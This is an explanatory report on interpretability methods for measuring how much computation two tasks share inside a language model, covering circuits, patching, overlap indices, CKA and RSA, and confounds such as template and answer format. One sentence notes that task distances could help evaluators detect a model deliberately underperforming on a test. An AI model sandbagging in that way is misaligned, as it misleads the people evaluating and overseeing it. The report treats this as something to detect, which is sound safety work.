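# Measuring how much computation two tasks share inside a neural network

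## What it means for two tasks to share computation

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and a single model does many different tasks. It continues "The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is" with "5", the same sum written in words with "five", and "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". A person would group the two sums together, but the network could just as well group the tasks by vocabulary, using the same internal machinery for the sum in words and the grammar example. Both are made of English words, while the two sums have no number or operator symbols in common.

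Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared these tasks and seven others in five openly available models, the largest with about 8 billion weights. For each task they picked the 2.5% of the network's internal connections that mattered most for the right answer. They then ran the network on a second task with only those connections working normally, and set all the others to the values they take on an input with a different correct answer. A score of 1 means that the restricted network favours the right answer as strongly as the intact network does. A score of 0 means that it favours the right answer no more than the intact network does when given the input with the different answer. In Qwen3-8B, the connections picked for sums in digits score 0.53 on sums in words, compared with 0.57 for the connections picked for sums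 in words. The connections for sums in digits score −0.01 on verb agreement.

By this test, the two kinds of sum are nearly interchangeable, while grammar is separate. Kisako and colleagues also counted the connections each pair of tasks has in common. The overlap is low for nearly every pair, though relatively high for the two kinds of sum. The researchers suggest that a few connections account for much of the network's performance on several tasks. A count weights all connections equally, so a low count does not establish that two tasks run independently.

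### The parts that do the computing

All five models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. That running list is the residual stream. In every layer two kinds of part read from the stream and add their output back to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

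An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer has many heads working in parallel. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a table of numbers, passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second table. Each value it computes is called a neuron.

The entries in those tables are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. An activation is the value that a part of the network has for one input. Training uses the loss, a single number for how far the network's prediction is from the right answer, and the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

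Researchers learn what a part of a network does by ablating it and seeing how the answer changes. Ablating a part means replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. A task's circuit is the small set of parts, or of connections between them, found to be causally responsible for the task. Methods differ in which parts they count. This report uses "unit" for whatever a given method counts, such as a weight, a neuron or an attention head, and "component" for a coarse unit, meaning an attention head or a whole MLP block.

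In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, pairs of arithmetic questions and replaced activations on one question with those from the other. The effect was largest near the end of the question, in the attention of the middle layers and in somewhat later MLP blocks. They then used pairs with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The later MLP blocks' share of the total MLP effect, measured at the last token and on a logarithmic scale, fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the attention effect hardly changed. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the end of the question and the later MLP blocks supply the result.

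### A proposal for a map of tasks

Comparisons like these cover a few tasks at a time. In *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, a LessWrong forum post dated 24 February, Kaarel, RP and jake_mendel (2024) proposed the more ambitious goal of mapping everything a network does. They picture the network as a collection of simple circuits, one for each task, and a classifier that identifies which circuits the current input needs. Their example is indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to" with "Anna". One part of the network would find the right name, and another would detect that the input requires this task.

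The circuits can overlap, and the map records how much. The map is a tree in which tasks that share more computation join closer to the leaves. In the simplest possible tree, every task would branch directly off a single trunk. The network would identify the task and then run the matching algorithm, and no two algorithms would have anything in common. The post describes this case as unlikely. A commenter on the post doubted that a tree is the right shape in general, but had no counterexample.

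The classifier is the more speculative half of the picture. Perhaps all the circuits run all the time, and those that don't apply to the input produce little output. Kaarel, RP and jake_mendel raise this objection themselves, and point out that the best-known circuit study of indirect object identification could not have settled it. That study replaced activations with their averages over other sentences of the same kind. A part that only detects "this is an indirect object sentence" has the same activation on all of them, so the replacement leaves it intact and the study cannot find it. The experiment by Kisako and colleagues has the same limitation. It compares each sum with another sum, and scores a connection by multiplying a gradient by the difference in activation between the two. A part that recognises sums as sums has no such difference and scores zero. Their circuits can therefore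 show whether two tasks share the parts that tell one answer from another within a task, but not whether they share the parts that recognise the tasks.

Why want such a map at all? The post gives several reasons, and three of them have practical weight.

One use of a map of tasks is to guide reverse engineering. Researchers could use it to decide which tasks to study together, and at what level of detail. They could also check their explanations against it, since an account of the network that treats two closely related tasks as unrelated is probably wrong somewhere.

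Another is unlearning, the attempt to remove a capability from a trained model. The post's example is a model that should help design vaccines but be unable to design a biological weapon. Suppose that the knowledge for both follows one long path that forks near the end. Developers can then remove the weapons branch back to the fork, but any deeper removal also removes vaccine design. Depth matters because it determines how much further training would restore the capability. Judging by the evidence from Qwen3-8B, removing the ability to do sums in digits at all deeply would presumably damage sums in words and leave verb agreement mostly intact. According to the post, this account may not hold for a system that reasons well enough to rediscover what it has lost.

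A distance between tasks would also provide a unit for measuring generalization, meaning how far from familiar tasks a system can go and still succeed. Researchers might then be able to compare networks with people. The same distances could help in safety testing. If a model fails one task but does well on all the tasks close to it, an evaluator has some reason to suspect that it is deliberately underperforming.

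The post lists about a dozen candidate methods for measuring the distances, grouped by what the researcher inspects. Some compare activations, for instance by checking whether two tasks produce similar ones, or whether a simple classifier that tells true English sentences from false ones by their activations also works on Spanish sentences. Others look at learning, by testing whether training on one task improves performance on another. The last group looks at weights, using gradients or the damage caused by ablations. The post includes no experiments, and it cautions that the list was written quickly and that any given method might not measure any reasonable kind of similarity.

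### Four things that "share" can mean

That sorting follows the researcher's tools. It is at least as useful to sort by the claim that a measurement supports, because people who say that two tasks share computation mean at least four different things:

- The same units are active on both tasks.
- Both tasks need the same units, so that ablating them damages both.
- Training on either task would change the same weights.
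- Practice on one task makes the network better at the other.

These are four different quantities, and a very small imaginary network can show how they differ. The network takes in a number and a label for the task, which is either to triple the number or to copy it. It has four units, and its output is the sum of each unit's activation times its outgoing weight. Let the number be 1, so the correct answers are 3 and 1, and let the loss be half the squared error.

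| Unit | Activation when tripling | Activation when copying | Outgoing weight | Gradient from tripling | Gradient from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Idle | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Tripling | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Copying | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The network outputs 2.5 instead of 3, and 1.5 instead of 1. Each task activates three units, and two of these are active on both tasks. The usual measure of this overlap is the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union, which here is 2/4, or 0.5.

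Ablation gives a lower index, 1/3. Setting the idle unit to zero changes nothing, because its outgoing weight is zero, while setting any other unit to zero makes the answer worse on every task where that unit is active. Tripling and copying therefore each need the common unit and one unit of their own, so they share one of the three units they need between them.

The next measure is which weights training would change. Training on either task would change the weights of the common unit and the idle unit, so the idle unit is included again although neither task needs it. However, training on tripling would increase these weights, while training on copying would decrease them. One training step on tripling, with a step size of 0.2, improves its answer from 2.5 to 2.8 but worsens the answer for copying from 1.5 to 1.7. Training on one task therefore harms the other, even though they have half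 their active units in common.

If training on both tasks continued until both answers were right, the gradients would shrink to zero, and comparing them would no longer show whether the tasks share computation. Ablating the common unit would still show that both tasks depend on it as much as before.

The example doesn't depend on the network's size, and researchers also find these gaps in real networks, which are far larger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) concerns the second meaning and adds a test that compares the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. If the damage is about equal, the task does need its circuit, but the circuit isn't specific to the task. On the fourth meaning, *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks* (2023) reports that training on one task brings a surprising amount of progress on tasks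 that look quite dissimilar, and more when the training task has diverse classes. This progress may come from general-purpose machinery that nearly any training would build, so it is weak evidence of a particular relationship between the two tasks.

### Similarity, distance and direction

A similarity measure rises as two tasks become more alike, while a distance measure falls and is zero between a task and itself. Subtracting a similarity that runs from 0 to 1 from 1 gives a distance. The two are easy to reverse by mistake, and two of the formulas that Kaarel, RP and jake_mendel present as distances rise with similarity.

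The first concerns gradients and is written *d* = 1 − (angle between the two gradients)/π. This gives 1 for identical gradients, 0 for opposite gradients, and 0.27 for the conflicting tasks in the imaginary network. The distance is the angle divided by π, without subtracting it from 1.

The other concerns pre-training, the first phase of training, on a large body of text. It measures the distance from task A to task B by comparing the loss on B of three models: one trained on all the data, one trained without the data for B, and one trained without the data for either task.

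*d* = 1 − (loss without B − loss with everything) / (loss without A and B − loss with everything)

Suppose the loss is 1 when the network trains on all the data and 2 when it trains without B's data. If A doesn't help with B, removing A's data as well leaves the loss at 2, so the fraction is 1 and *d* is 0. If training on A had given the network much of what B requires, the loss might rise to 5, which makes *d* 0.75. So *d*, which is meant to be a distance, increases the more A helps. Using the fraction alone puts different tasks in the right order, but it gives a task compared with itself a value of 1, the same as a task that doesn't help at all, because the same data can't be removed twice.

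Some measures also depend on direction. The Jaccard index of A and B is the same in either order, but testing task A's circuit on task B can give a different score from testing B's circuit on A. Kisako and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" scores 0.94 on verb agreement, whereas the verb agreement circuit scores 0.49 on pronouns. Part of that gap comes from a difference in scale, because the verb agreement circuit scores 1.60 on its own task and the pronoun circuit scores 0.99 on its own. Dividing each cross-task score by the score of the tested task's own circuit gives 0.59 and 0.49. In Qwen3-8B the order is reversed, with the pronoun circuit scoring 0.22 on verbs and the verb circuit scoring 0.48 on pronouns. Neither model's results are enough to conclude that one of these tasks contains the other.

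An asymmetric measure would ideally show whether one task contains another. If doing task A involves doing task B, A's circuit should be able to do B, but B's circuit should not be able to do all of A. Averaging the scores from the two directions gives the single number per pair needed to build a tree of tasks, but it discards this information.

Kisako and colleagues included a pair of tasks in which one should contain the other. Working out 6 + 2 * 5 seems to require knowing that 2 * 5 comes first, so they made a separate task of naming the part to calculate first. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for sums in digits scores 0.43 on this smaller task, compared with 0.51 for the task's own circuit. The smaller task's circuit scores 0.29 on the sums, compared with 0.58 for the sums' own circuit. The 0.43 is almost no evidence of containment, though, because nearly any circuit scores about that high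 on the smaller task. The circuit for verb agreement scores 0.40, and the circuits for pronouns and for naming categories ("roses, and other" … "flower") score 0.41 each. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, which may partly explain these results. When they scored whole answers in Qwen3-8B, most of the grammar and vocabulary circuits did worse on this task.

A number of this kind is hard to interpret without others to compare it with, especially the value expected by chance. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 neurons at the output of one MLP block in GPT-J by their effect on each of several tasks, then compared the top 400 for each task. Sums written in digits and sums written in words share 50% of these neurons. Sums and the simpler task of repeating a number from the question share 22% or 23%. Sums and factual questions share between 9% and 10%, which is about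 the 9.8% expected from two random rankings.

For ablations, the counterpart of a random ranking is a random choice of units. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), ablating a selected group of attention heads in OLMo, a model with roughly a billion weights, lowered accuracy on one task by 80.5 percentage points. Ablating equally many random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average over ten draws, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so most of the damage came from losing that many heads in those layers. Earlier work often lacks such controls. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes this criticism of a finding that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium share about 78% of their attention heads. That figure comes from one extraction per task, with no statistical controls.

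Even with a baseline, the measured overlap depends on how many units the researcher counts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The Jaccard index across all three formats is highest when roughly the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer are counted, and it falls as more are included, because lower-ranked neurons tend to be used for only one format. A researcher who counts 100 neurons per layer will therefore report more sharing than one who counts 1,000, for the same network and tasks. This is less of a problem for comparisons within one study, where the cutoff is the same for every pair of tasks. Kaarel, RP and jake_mendel likewise expect their similarity measures to be meaningful only relative to one another. For example, a similarity of 0.08 is uninformative alone but becomes interesting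 if most other pairs in the same network score about 0.002.

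## Choosing the tasks and the inputs that stand for them

Researchers can only test a network on subtraction by giving it particular subtraction problems. Any distance they measure between two tasks is therefore a distance between two datasets, and choosing different problems, or wording them differently, can change that distance even if the network stays the same.

Circuits for the same task can differ greatly depending on the inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentences followed several templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for the words that vary. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Measured by the Jaccard index, circuits for verb agreement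 in two templates can therefore differ about as much as circuits for any two tasks could. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for performance, with circuits from one variant of a task working on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs.

Counting shared attention heads can also miss differences in the signals those heads read. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), one head has the same role in indirect object identification whichever name comes first, but the signals it reads in the two cases point in partly opposite directions.

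### Fixed tasks or discovered tasks

Most studies choose the tasks in advance. The researcher's dataset may therefore combine inputs that the network processes very differently, or leave out some that it processes in the same way. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* treats such a mismatch as plausibly the default.

A researcher can instead measure distances between single inputs, cluster the inputs, and treat the clusters as the tasks. This requires a measure that works on single inputs, such as a comparison of activations or gradients. The researcher also has to work out what the inputs in each cluster have in common, which may be only a template or a prompt length. A reasonable compromise is to fix the tasks in advance but record the template, format and operation of every input, then check which of these labels the distances between inputs correlate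 with.

### Minimal pairs select a computation

With plain inputs, the researcher runs the network on "132 - 129 =" and records what is active. The record mixes everything the network does with that text, from reading digits to finding the answer. A minimal pair narrows this down. It consists of two inputs that differ in one relevant detail, so that the correct answer changes. Activation patching copies a unit's activation from one half of the pair into a run on the other half and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change for all units at once:

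score of a unit = (activation on one half − activation on the other half) × gradient

Here the gradient is how fast the output changes as the unit's activation changes. A unit scores high only if its activation differs between the halves and the output depends on that activation.

The detail that changes therefore determines which steps of the computation become visible:

| Other half of the pair for "132 - 129 =" | Change in the answer | Steps that should become visible |
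|---|---|---|
| 132 - 128 = | 3 to 4 | Carrying the second number to the end; working out the result |
| 142 - 129 = | 3 to 13 | Carrying the first number to the end; working out the result |
| 132 + 129 = | 3 to 261 | Reading the operator; selecting subtraction; working out the result |
| 132 , 129 , | 3 to no fixed answer | Recognising a problem to solve, and everything that depends on it |

These expectations fit what researchers know about arithmetic in language models. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), each important attention head in Llama3-8B copies information to the final token from a single position, either a number or the operator. Changing 129 to 128 should barely affect a head that copies the minus sign, so the head should score near zero. Information about the two numbers can also enter the residual stream at different layers. In one of the subtraction experiments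 in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), it enters in layer 19 for the first number and from layer 17 for the second.

In a letter-counting task, the choice of altered prompt matters even when the correct answer is the same. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) starts from "The number of a's in apple is" and changes either the word, to "ada", or the letter, to "p". Both changes turn the correct answer from 1 into 2, but the first exposes the parts of the network that track the word, and the second exposes the parts that track which letter to count. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the same distinction for multiple-choice questions by swapping either the symbol of the correct option or its content, and remarks that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task".

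Two studies of "arithmetic" may measure different things if they contrast different inputs. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) finds arithmetic circuits by changing the operator, as in 44 + 22 and 44 - 22. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a number, as in 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The overlaps they report would not be directly comparable even for the same network. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) changes the operator in word problems, contrasting "gave her B more stickers" with "took B of her stickers" while keeping the names and digits the same.

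### Why common computation cancels out

A unit that recognises arithmetic scores zero when both halves of a pair are arithmetic problems. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it cannot find parts that detect political leaders in general or determine that the answer should be a country.

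Mean ablation also misses the recogniser if the mean is taken over one task's own data, but a mean over more varied data can reveal it. If the recogniser's activation is 1 on every arithmetic problem and 0 on other text, its mean over subtraction problems is 1, so ablating it on those problems changes nothing. Its mean over an even mixture of subtraction problems and verb agreement sentences is 0.5, so using that mean instead halves its activation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* takes means over problems with all four operators, which can reveal parts that separate subtraction from the other operations but not parts that recognise arithmetic in general.

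In a task tree, these omissions are probably worst near the trunk. If addition and subtraction share a stage that recognises arithmetic, neither measured circuit includes that stage, and the measured overlap understates what they share. One remedy is to pair each input with one that is not an instance of the task, like "132 , 129 ," in the table. For indirect object identification, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing a name so that no name occurs twice. Another remedy is to use a single reference set, drawn from all the tasks, for every mean ablation. Setting activations to zero would also reveal the shared stage, but zero has no special meaning for most units and may put the network in a state it never normally enters.

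### Position, length and accuracy

The researcher must also choose which tokens to measure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, the first MLP block matters at the numbers and the operator, while middle and late MLP blocks matter at the final token. Measuring only at the final token therefore misses much of the reading stage, where digits and number words presumably differ most. Averaging over all tokens includes that stage but gives vocabulary more influence on the result. The final token is also the only one that is easy to match across formats, since "132" and "one hundred thirty-two" do not line up token by token. The researcher should make the same choice for every task.

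The two prompts in a minimal pair must be the same length, because patching requires a counterpart for every position. De Varda and colleagues drop pairs whose prompts differ in token count. Such a filter can remove more pairs in one language than in another, so the number that remain for each task is worth reporting.

Tokenization also affects the answers. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the Llama and GPT-2 models in its tests write a numerical answer as one token, while the Qwen and Gemma models write one digit at a time. For a digit-by-digit model, "132 - 129 =" and "162 - 129 =" make a useless pair if the researcher scores only the first token, because the answers, 3 and 33, both start with 3.

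Many studies keep only the items that the network answers correctly. This makes sense, since a circuit that produces wrong answers isn't a circuit for the task, but it can leave an unusual sample. Across the 13 models that de Varda and colleagues tested, median accuracy was 87.4% on sums written in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The few Italian sums left after this filtering would probably be the easy ones.

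De Varda and colleagues use whatever answers the model gives, right or wrong. They measure how strongly it prefers its answer to the plus version of a problem over its answer to the minus version, and drop pairs where the two answers are identical. The wrong answers that remain affect the measured overlap. Among the top 1% of MLP neurons, the Jaccard index with the digit circuit is 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and accuracy declines in the same order. Within each language, correctly solved items also tend to rely more on the digit circuit. Because the models fail most of the Italian sums, the low Italian figure is not good evidence that they have separate machinery for them. Reporting each task's accuracy, and computing distances both with and without the failures, would help show whether low overlap reflects separate machinery or failure at the task.

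### Confounds and a two-by-two design

Two tasks can look close because their datasets have something else in common. The main candidates are vocabulary, template, answer format and output token.

Careful choice of inputs can control some confounds, such as the presence of particular words. Kisako and colleagues test sentence structure with pairs such as "many students study", where the answer is "students", and "students often study", where it is "study". Both candidate answers appear in both phrases, so the presence of either word doesn't reveal the answer. Templates are harder to control because a task can be phrased in unlimited ways. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two prompting styles for the same task share some attention heads, while unrelated tasks often use different ones. Changing the template therefore doesn't necessarily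 change all of the computation a task uses, but with only one template per task, researchers can't separate the effects of the task from those of the template.

A two-by-two design separates operation from format. It might use these minimal pairs:

| | Digits | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 44 + 22 = / 54 + 22 = | forty-four plus twenty-two equals / fifty-four plus twenty-two equals |
| Subtraction | 88 - 22 = / 98 - 22 = | eighty-eight minus twenty-two equals / ninety-eight minus twenty-two equals |

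In every cell the answer changes from 66 to 76, so the answers match across cells and the first digit differs within each pair. Each pair changes a number rather than the operator. If the operator changed, the addition and subtraction pairs would contain the same two prompts in reverse order, and their circuits would be nearly identical by construction. The prompts should also specify the same answer format throughout. Otherwise the answers to the word problems may be number words, which would confound input format with output format.

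The distances along the sides of the square then have four basic patterns:

| Same operation, different format | Same format, different operation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The network groups these problems by operation |
| Large | Small | It groups them by format, or the measure is following vocabulary |
| Small | Small | All four use common machinery, or the measure is insensitive |
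| Large | Large | The four are separate, or the measure is mostly noise |

A fifth task, such as verb agreement, helps test for the third pattern, because a sensitive measure should place it farther from the other four. To test for the fourth, the researcher can split one cell's data in half and check that the distance between the halves is small.

Operation and format may also contribute equally, in which case each side of the square might have length 1 and each diagonal length 2. No tree can reproduce those distances, because a tree has to split by operation first or by format first. A clustering program would still produce a tree, but small random variations in the data would determine which split came first.

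### Evidence on answer format from judging tasks

Developers often use language models to grade text, and the grade can depend on how they ask for it. Gemma-3-12B rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five models: Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion.

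The models judged whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one statement follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a response is and how positive a review is. Each task used the same items in two formats, one asking for a rating from 1 to 5 and the other for a categorical answer such as yes or no. Each minimal pair consisted of two inputs with the same template but opposite correct judgements. Comparing the two inputs therefore cancels out the wording of the question, but not the last step from the judgement to an answer token, because the two inputs call for different tokens.

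In the rating format, the tasks share many components. For the components in Gemma-3-12B's 200 highest-scoring connections, the Jaccard index is 61% between grammar and logical consistency and 49% between grammar and helpfulness. For the connections themselves, it is only 16% to 42% across six pairs of tasks. The tasks thus connect many of the same components differently, and they look more similar when overlap is measured by components than by connections.

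Comparing the rating and yes/no versions of the same task shows the effect of format more directly. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads in the analysis belong to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the yes/no circuit. For sentence similarity, the two circuits share 10 of 25 heads. Across the models, the two similarity circuits overlap in the middle layers about as much as the rating circuits for different tasks do. In the final layers, the similarity rating circuit overlaps less with the similarity yes/no circuit than with the rating circuits for grammar, logical consistency and helpfulness. A distance computed from those layers alone would group the tasks by answer format.

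Feldhus and colleagues estimated how much overlap to expect between two circuits for the same task by splitting each rating dataset in half at random, ten times, and comparing the circuits from the halves. For the top 100 connections, the average overlap index on grammar was 75.6% in Qwen2.5-7B but 34.9% in Gemma-3-12B. Random sets of connections gave less than 7%. An overlap of 35% between two tasks would therefore indicate a clear difference between them in Qwen but possibly none in Gemma.

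Rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as using the other half of the data. Also renaming labels such as "Premise:" lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. In the worst case, sentence similarity in Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap of the top 50 connections fell from 62.1% with only the instruction reworded to 17.7% with the labels renamed too. This is below the 24% to 49% range reported for different judging tasks.

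Feldhus and colleagues conclude that a shared evaluator forms a judgement, which separate final stages turn into a rating or a label. To test this, they copied the shared components' activations from a prompt with a top rating into a prompt whose yes/no or categorical answer was negative. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive in at least 99% of cases on logical consistency, similarity and helpfulness. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in 96.8% of cases on similarity but 0.7% on logical consistency. They attribute the failures mainly to the final stages but acknowledge that the shared components may also carry information in a format-specific form. Components that are important in both formats may therefore not be interchangeable between them.

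### From distances between inputs to distances between tasks

If a measure gives a distance *d* between two single inputs, the simplest distance between tasks A and B is an average over all pairs with one input from each:

*D*(A, B) = average of *d*(*a*, *b*) over all *a* in A and *b* in B

This number means little without the spread within each task:

*S*(A) = average of *d*(*a*, *a*′) over all pairs of different inputs in A

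Suppose that addition and subtraction problems are 0.60 apart on average. If two addition problems are typically 0.58 apart, and two subtraction problems are as well, the tasks are barely distinguishable. If the spread is 0.20, they are well separated. Subtracting the average spread gives a corrected distance:

excess = *D*(A, B) − (*S*(A) + *S*(B))/2

The excess is 0.02 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. If *d* is the squared straight-line distance between activations, the excess estimates the squared distance between the two tasks' average activations.

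Many circuit studies average scores across inputs before selecting the parts of the circuit. De Varda and colleagues, for example, average each neuron's score over all items in a format and then select the top neurons. This reduces noise, but it hides the variation between items, and the average circuit may not match the circuit for any single input. A split-half comparison only partly makes up for this, because random halves contain the same mixture of templates.

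The average spread can hide separate groups of inputs within a task. Suppose a task has two equally common templates, and inputs are 0.4 apart within a template and 1 apart across templates. The average spread is about 0.7, which looks like one loose group. Plotting all the within-task distances would reveal the two groups. The researcher can then enter each template into the tree as a separate task and see whether the two join before either joins anything else.

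## Comparing the representations two tasks produce

The distances between tasks that are easiest to compute come from activations. The researcher runs the network on each task's inputs and records the residual stream at one layer and token. This list of numbers is the network's representation of the input. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, 200 addition problems give a table *X* with 200 rows and 4,096 columns, and 200 subtraction problems give a second table *Y* of the same size. Distance measures differ in how they reduce the two tables to one number. Repeating the calculation at every layer shows at which layers the two tasks' representations diverge.

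### Average activations

The simplest method averages the rows of each table and compares the two averages, *m*(A) and *m*(B). *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* lists two versions:

distance = length of *m*(A) − *m*(B)

cosine = *m*(A) · *m*(B) / (length of *m*(A) × length of *m*(B))

The cosine can be badly misleading when the two tasks' averages share a large offset. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, which makes the tasks look nearly identical. Almost all of that value comes from the first number, which is 10 on both tasks and so can't distinguish them. Subtracting the common mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The distance between the averages is 2 with or without the subtraction, because the offset cancels.

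The −1 is no more informative than the 0.98, because subtracting the common mean of only two tasks always leaves two opposite vectors. The correction becomes useful when the mean includes other tasks. If we add a third task with average (−5, 0), the common mean is (5, 0). The first two tasks become (5, 1) and (5, −1), with a cosine of 0.92, and each has a cosine of −0.98 with the third. These cosines are suitable for building a tree, which depends only on which tasks are closer than others, but they change with the set of tasks, so they can't be compared across studies.

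*The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) applies this corrected cosine to 22 tasks in nine models. It gives each task a profile of how far every attention head's activation departs from that head's mean over all the tasks, then clusters the tasks by the cosine between their profiles. The clearest division separates formal or structured tasks from the rest, and a finer division into five groups recurs in all nine models. The easy and hard versions of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, are always grouped together, which the paper attributes to a single multiple-choice mechanism. CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, is grouped with seven different sets of tasks across the models. The groups are unlikely to be noise because they recur, but they could still reflect prompt format, since two tasks with the same format would presumably be grouped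 together in every model.

### Covariances and leading subspaces

Two tasks can have the same average activation and still vary in different ways around it. The covariance matrix describes that variation, with one entry for each pair of units:

*C*(A) = average of (*x* − *m*(A))(*x* − *m*(A))ᵀ over all inputs *x* in A

An entry is positive if its two units tend to rise together. To compare two tasks, the researcher can treat each matrix as one long list of entries and take the cosine between the two lists. The result is 0 if the two tasks' activations vary along perpendicular directions and 1 if the matrices are proportional.

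With few inputs, most entries of such a large matrix are noisy. A common alternative keeps only the leading subspace, which consists of the *k* perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most (the first *k* principal components):

overlap = (1/*k*) × sum of the squared cosines between each of A's directions and each of B's

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and about *k* divided by the number of dimensions for random ones, so two random sets of ten directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 0.002. The choice of *k* can change the result a lot. If task A has variance 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and task B has the reverse, the overlap is 0 when *k* = 1 and 1 when *k* = 2. The cosine between the full covariance matrices, which doesn't depend on *k*, is 0.47.

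Covariances depend on how the researcher varied the inputs. If the addition problems vary in both numbers and the subtraction problems vary only in the second, the covariances will probably differ even if the network handles the two operations identically.

### Comparing the arrangement of items

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains that researchers use it to compare how different brain regions respond to the same stimuli. For each task, the researcher computes the distance between the representations of every pair of items, which gives a square table with one row and one column per item. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables, leaving out the diagonal and counting each pair once. The score is high when items that are close together on one task are also close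 together on the other.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for neural networks, is closely related but uses dot products instead of distances. After subtracting each column's mean from *X* and *Y*, the usual linear version is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The table *X*ᵀ*Y* has an entry for each pairing of a unit in *X* with a unit in *Y*, and the entry is large if the two vary together across items. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are the same up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no unit in one table correlates with any unit in the other.

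A network might receive four pairs of numbers, with each number either small (−1) or large (+1). It might add the numbers using one unit for the first and another for the second, repeat the first number using only the first unit, and repeat the second number using only the second unit.

| Pair of tasks | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Adding; repeating the first number | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Repeating the first number; repeating the second | 0 | −0.5 |

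The two measures rank the pairs in the same order but on different scales. Two unrelated arrangements score −0.5 because there are only four items, and the score would approach 0 with more items.

The measures also differ in what has to correspond between the two tables:

| Measure | Same units in both tables | Same items in both tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average activations | Required | Not required |
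| Covariance or leading subspace | Required | Not required |
| RSA | Not required | Required |
| CKA | Not required | Required |

RSA and CKA suit comparisons between separately trained networks, where neuron 5 in one has no particular relation to neuron 5 in the other. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives this as its reason for choosing CKA, and adds that the score doesn't identify which features are shared. Within one network, neuron 5 is the same neuron on both tasks, but RSA and CKA don't use this information. Suppose a network stores two numbers in units 1 and 2 when adding them, and in units 3 and 4, in the same arrangement, when subtracting them. CKA is then 1 even though the tasks have no active units in common, while the cosine between their covariances is 0. So if two tasks in one network have a high CKA, it is worth comparing their covariances at the same layer too.

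### Matching the items

RSA and CKA require each row of *X* to represent the same item as the corresponding row of *Y*. Most published uses meet this requirement by giving two networks the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* compares layers and separately trained image classifiers. *From FusHa to Folk* (2026) compares models of standard Arabic with models of Arabic dialects on parallel sentences, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models in all 91 pairs. These scores measure how similar two networks are, rather than how similar two tasks are inside one network.

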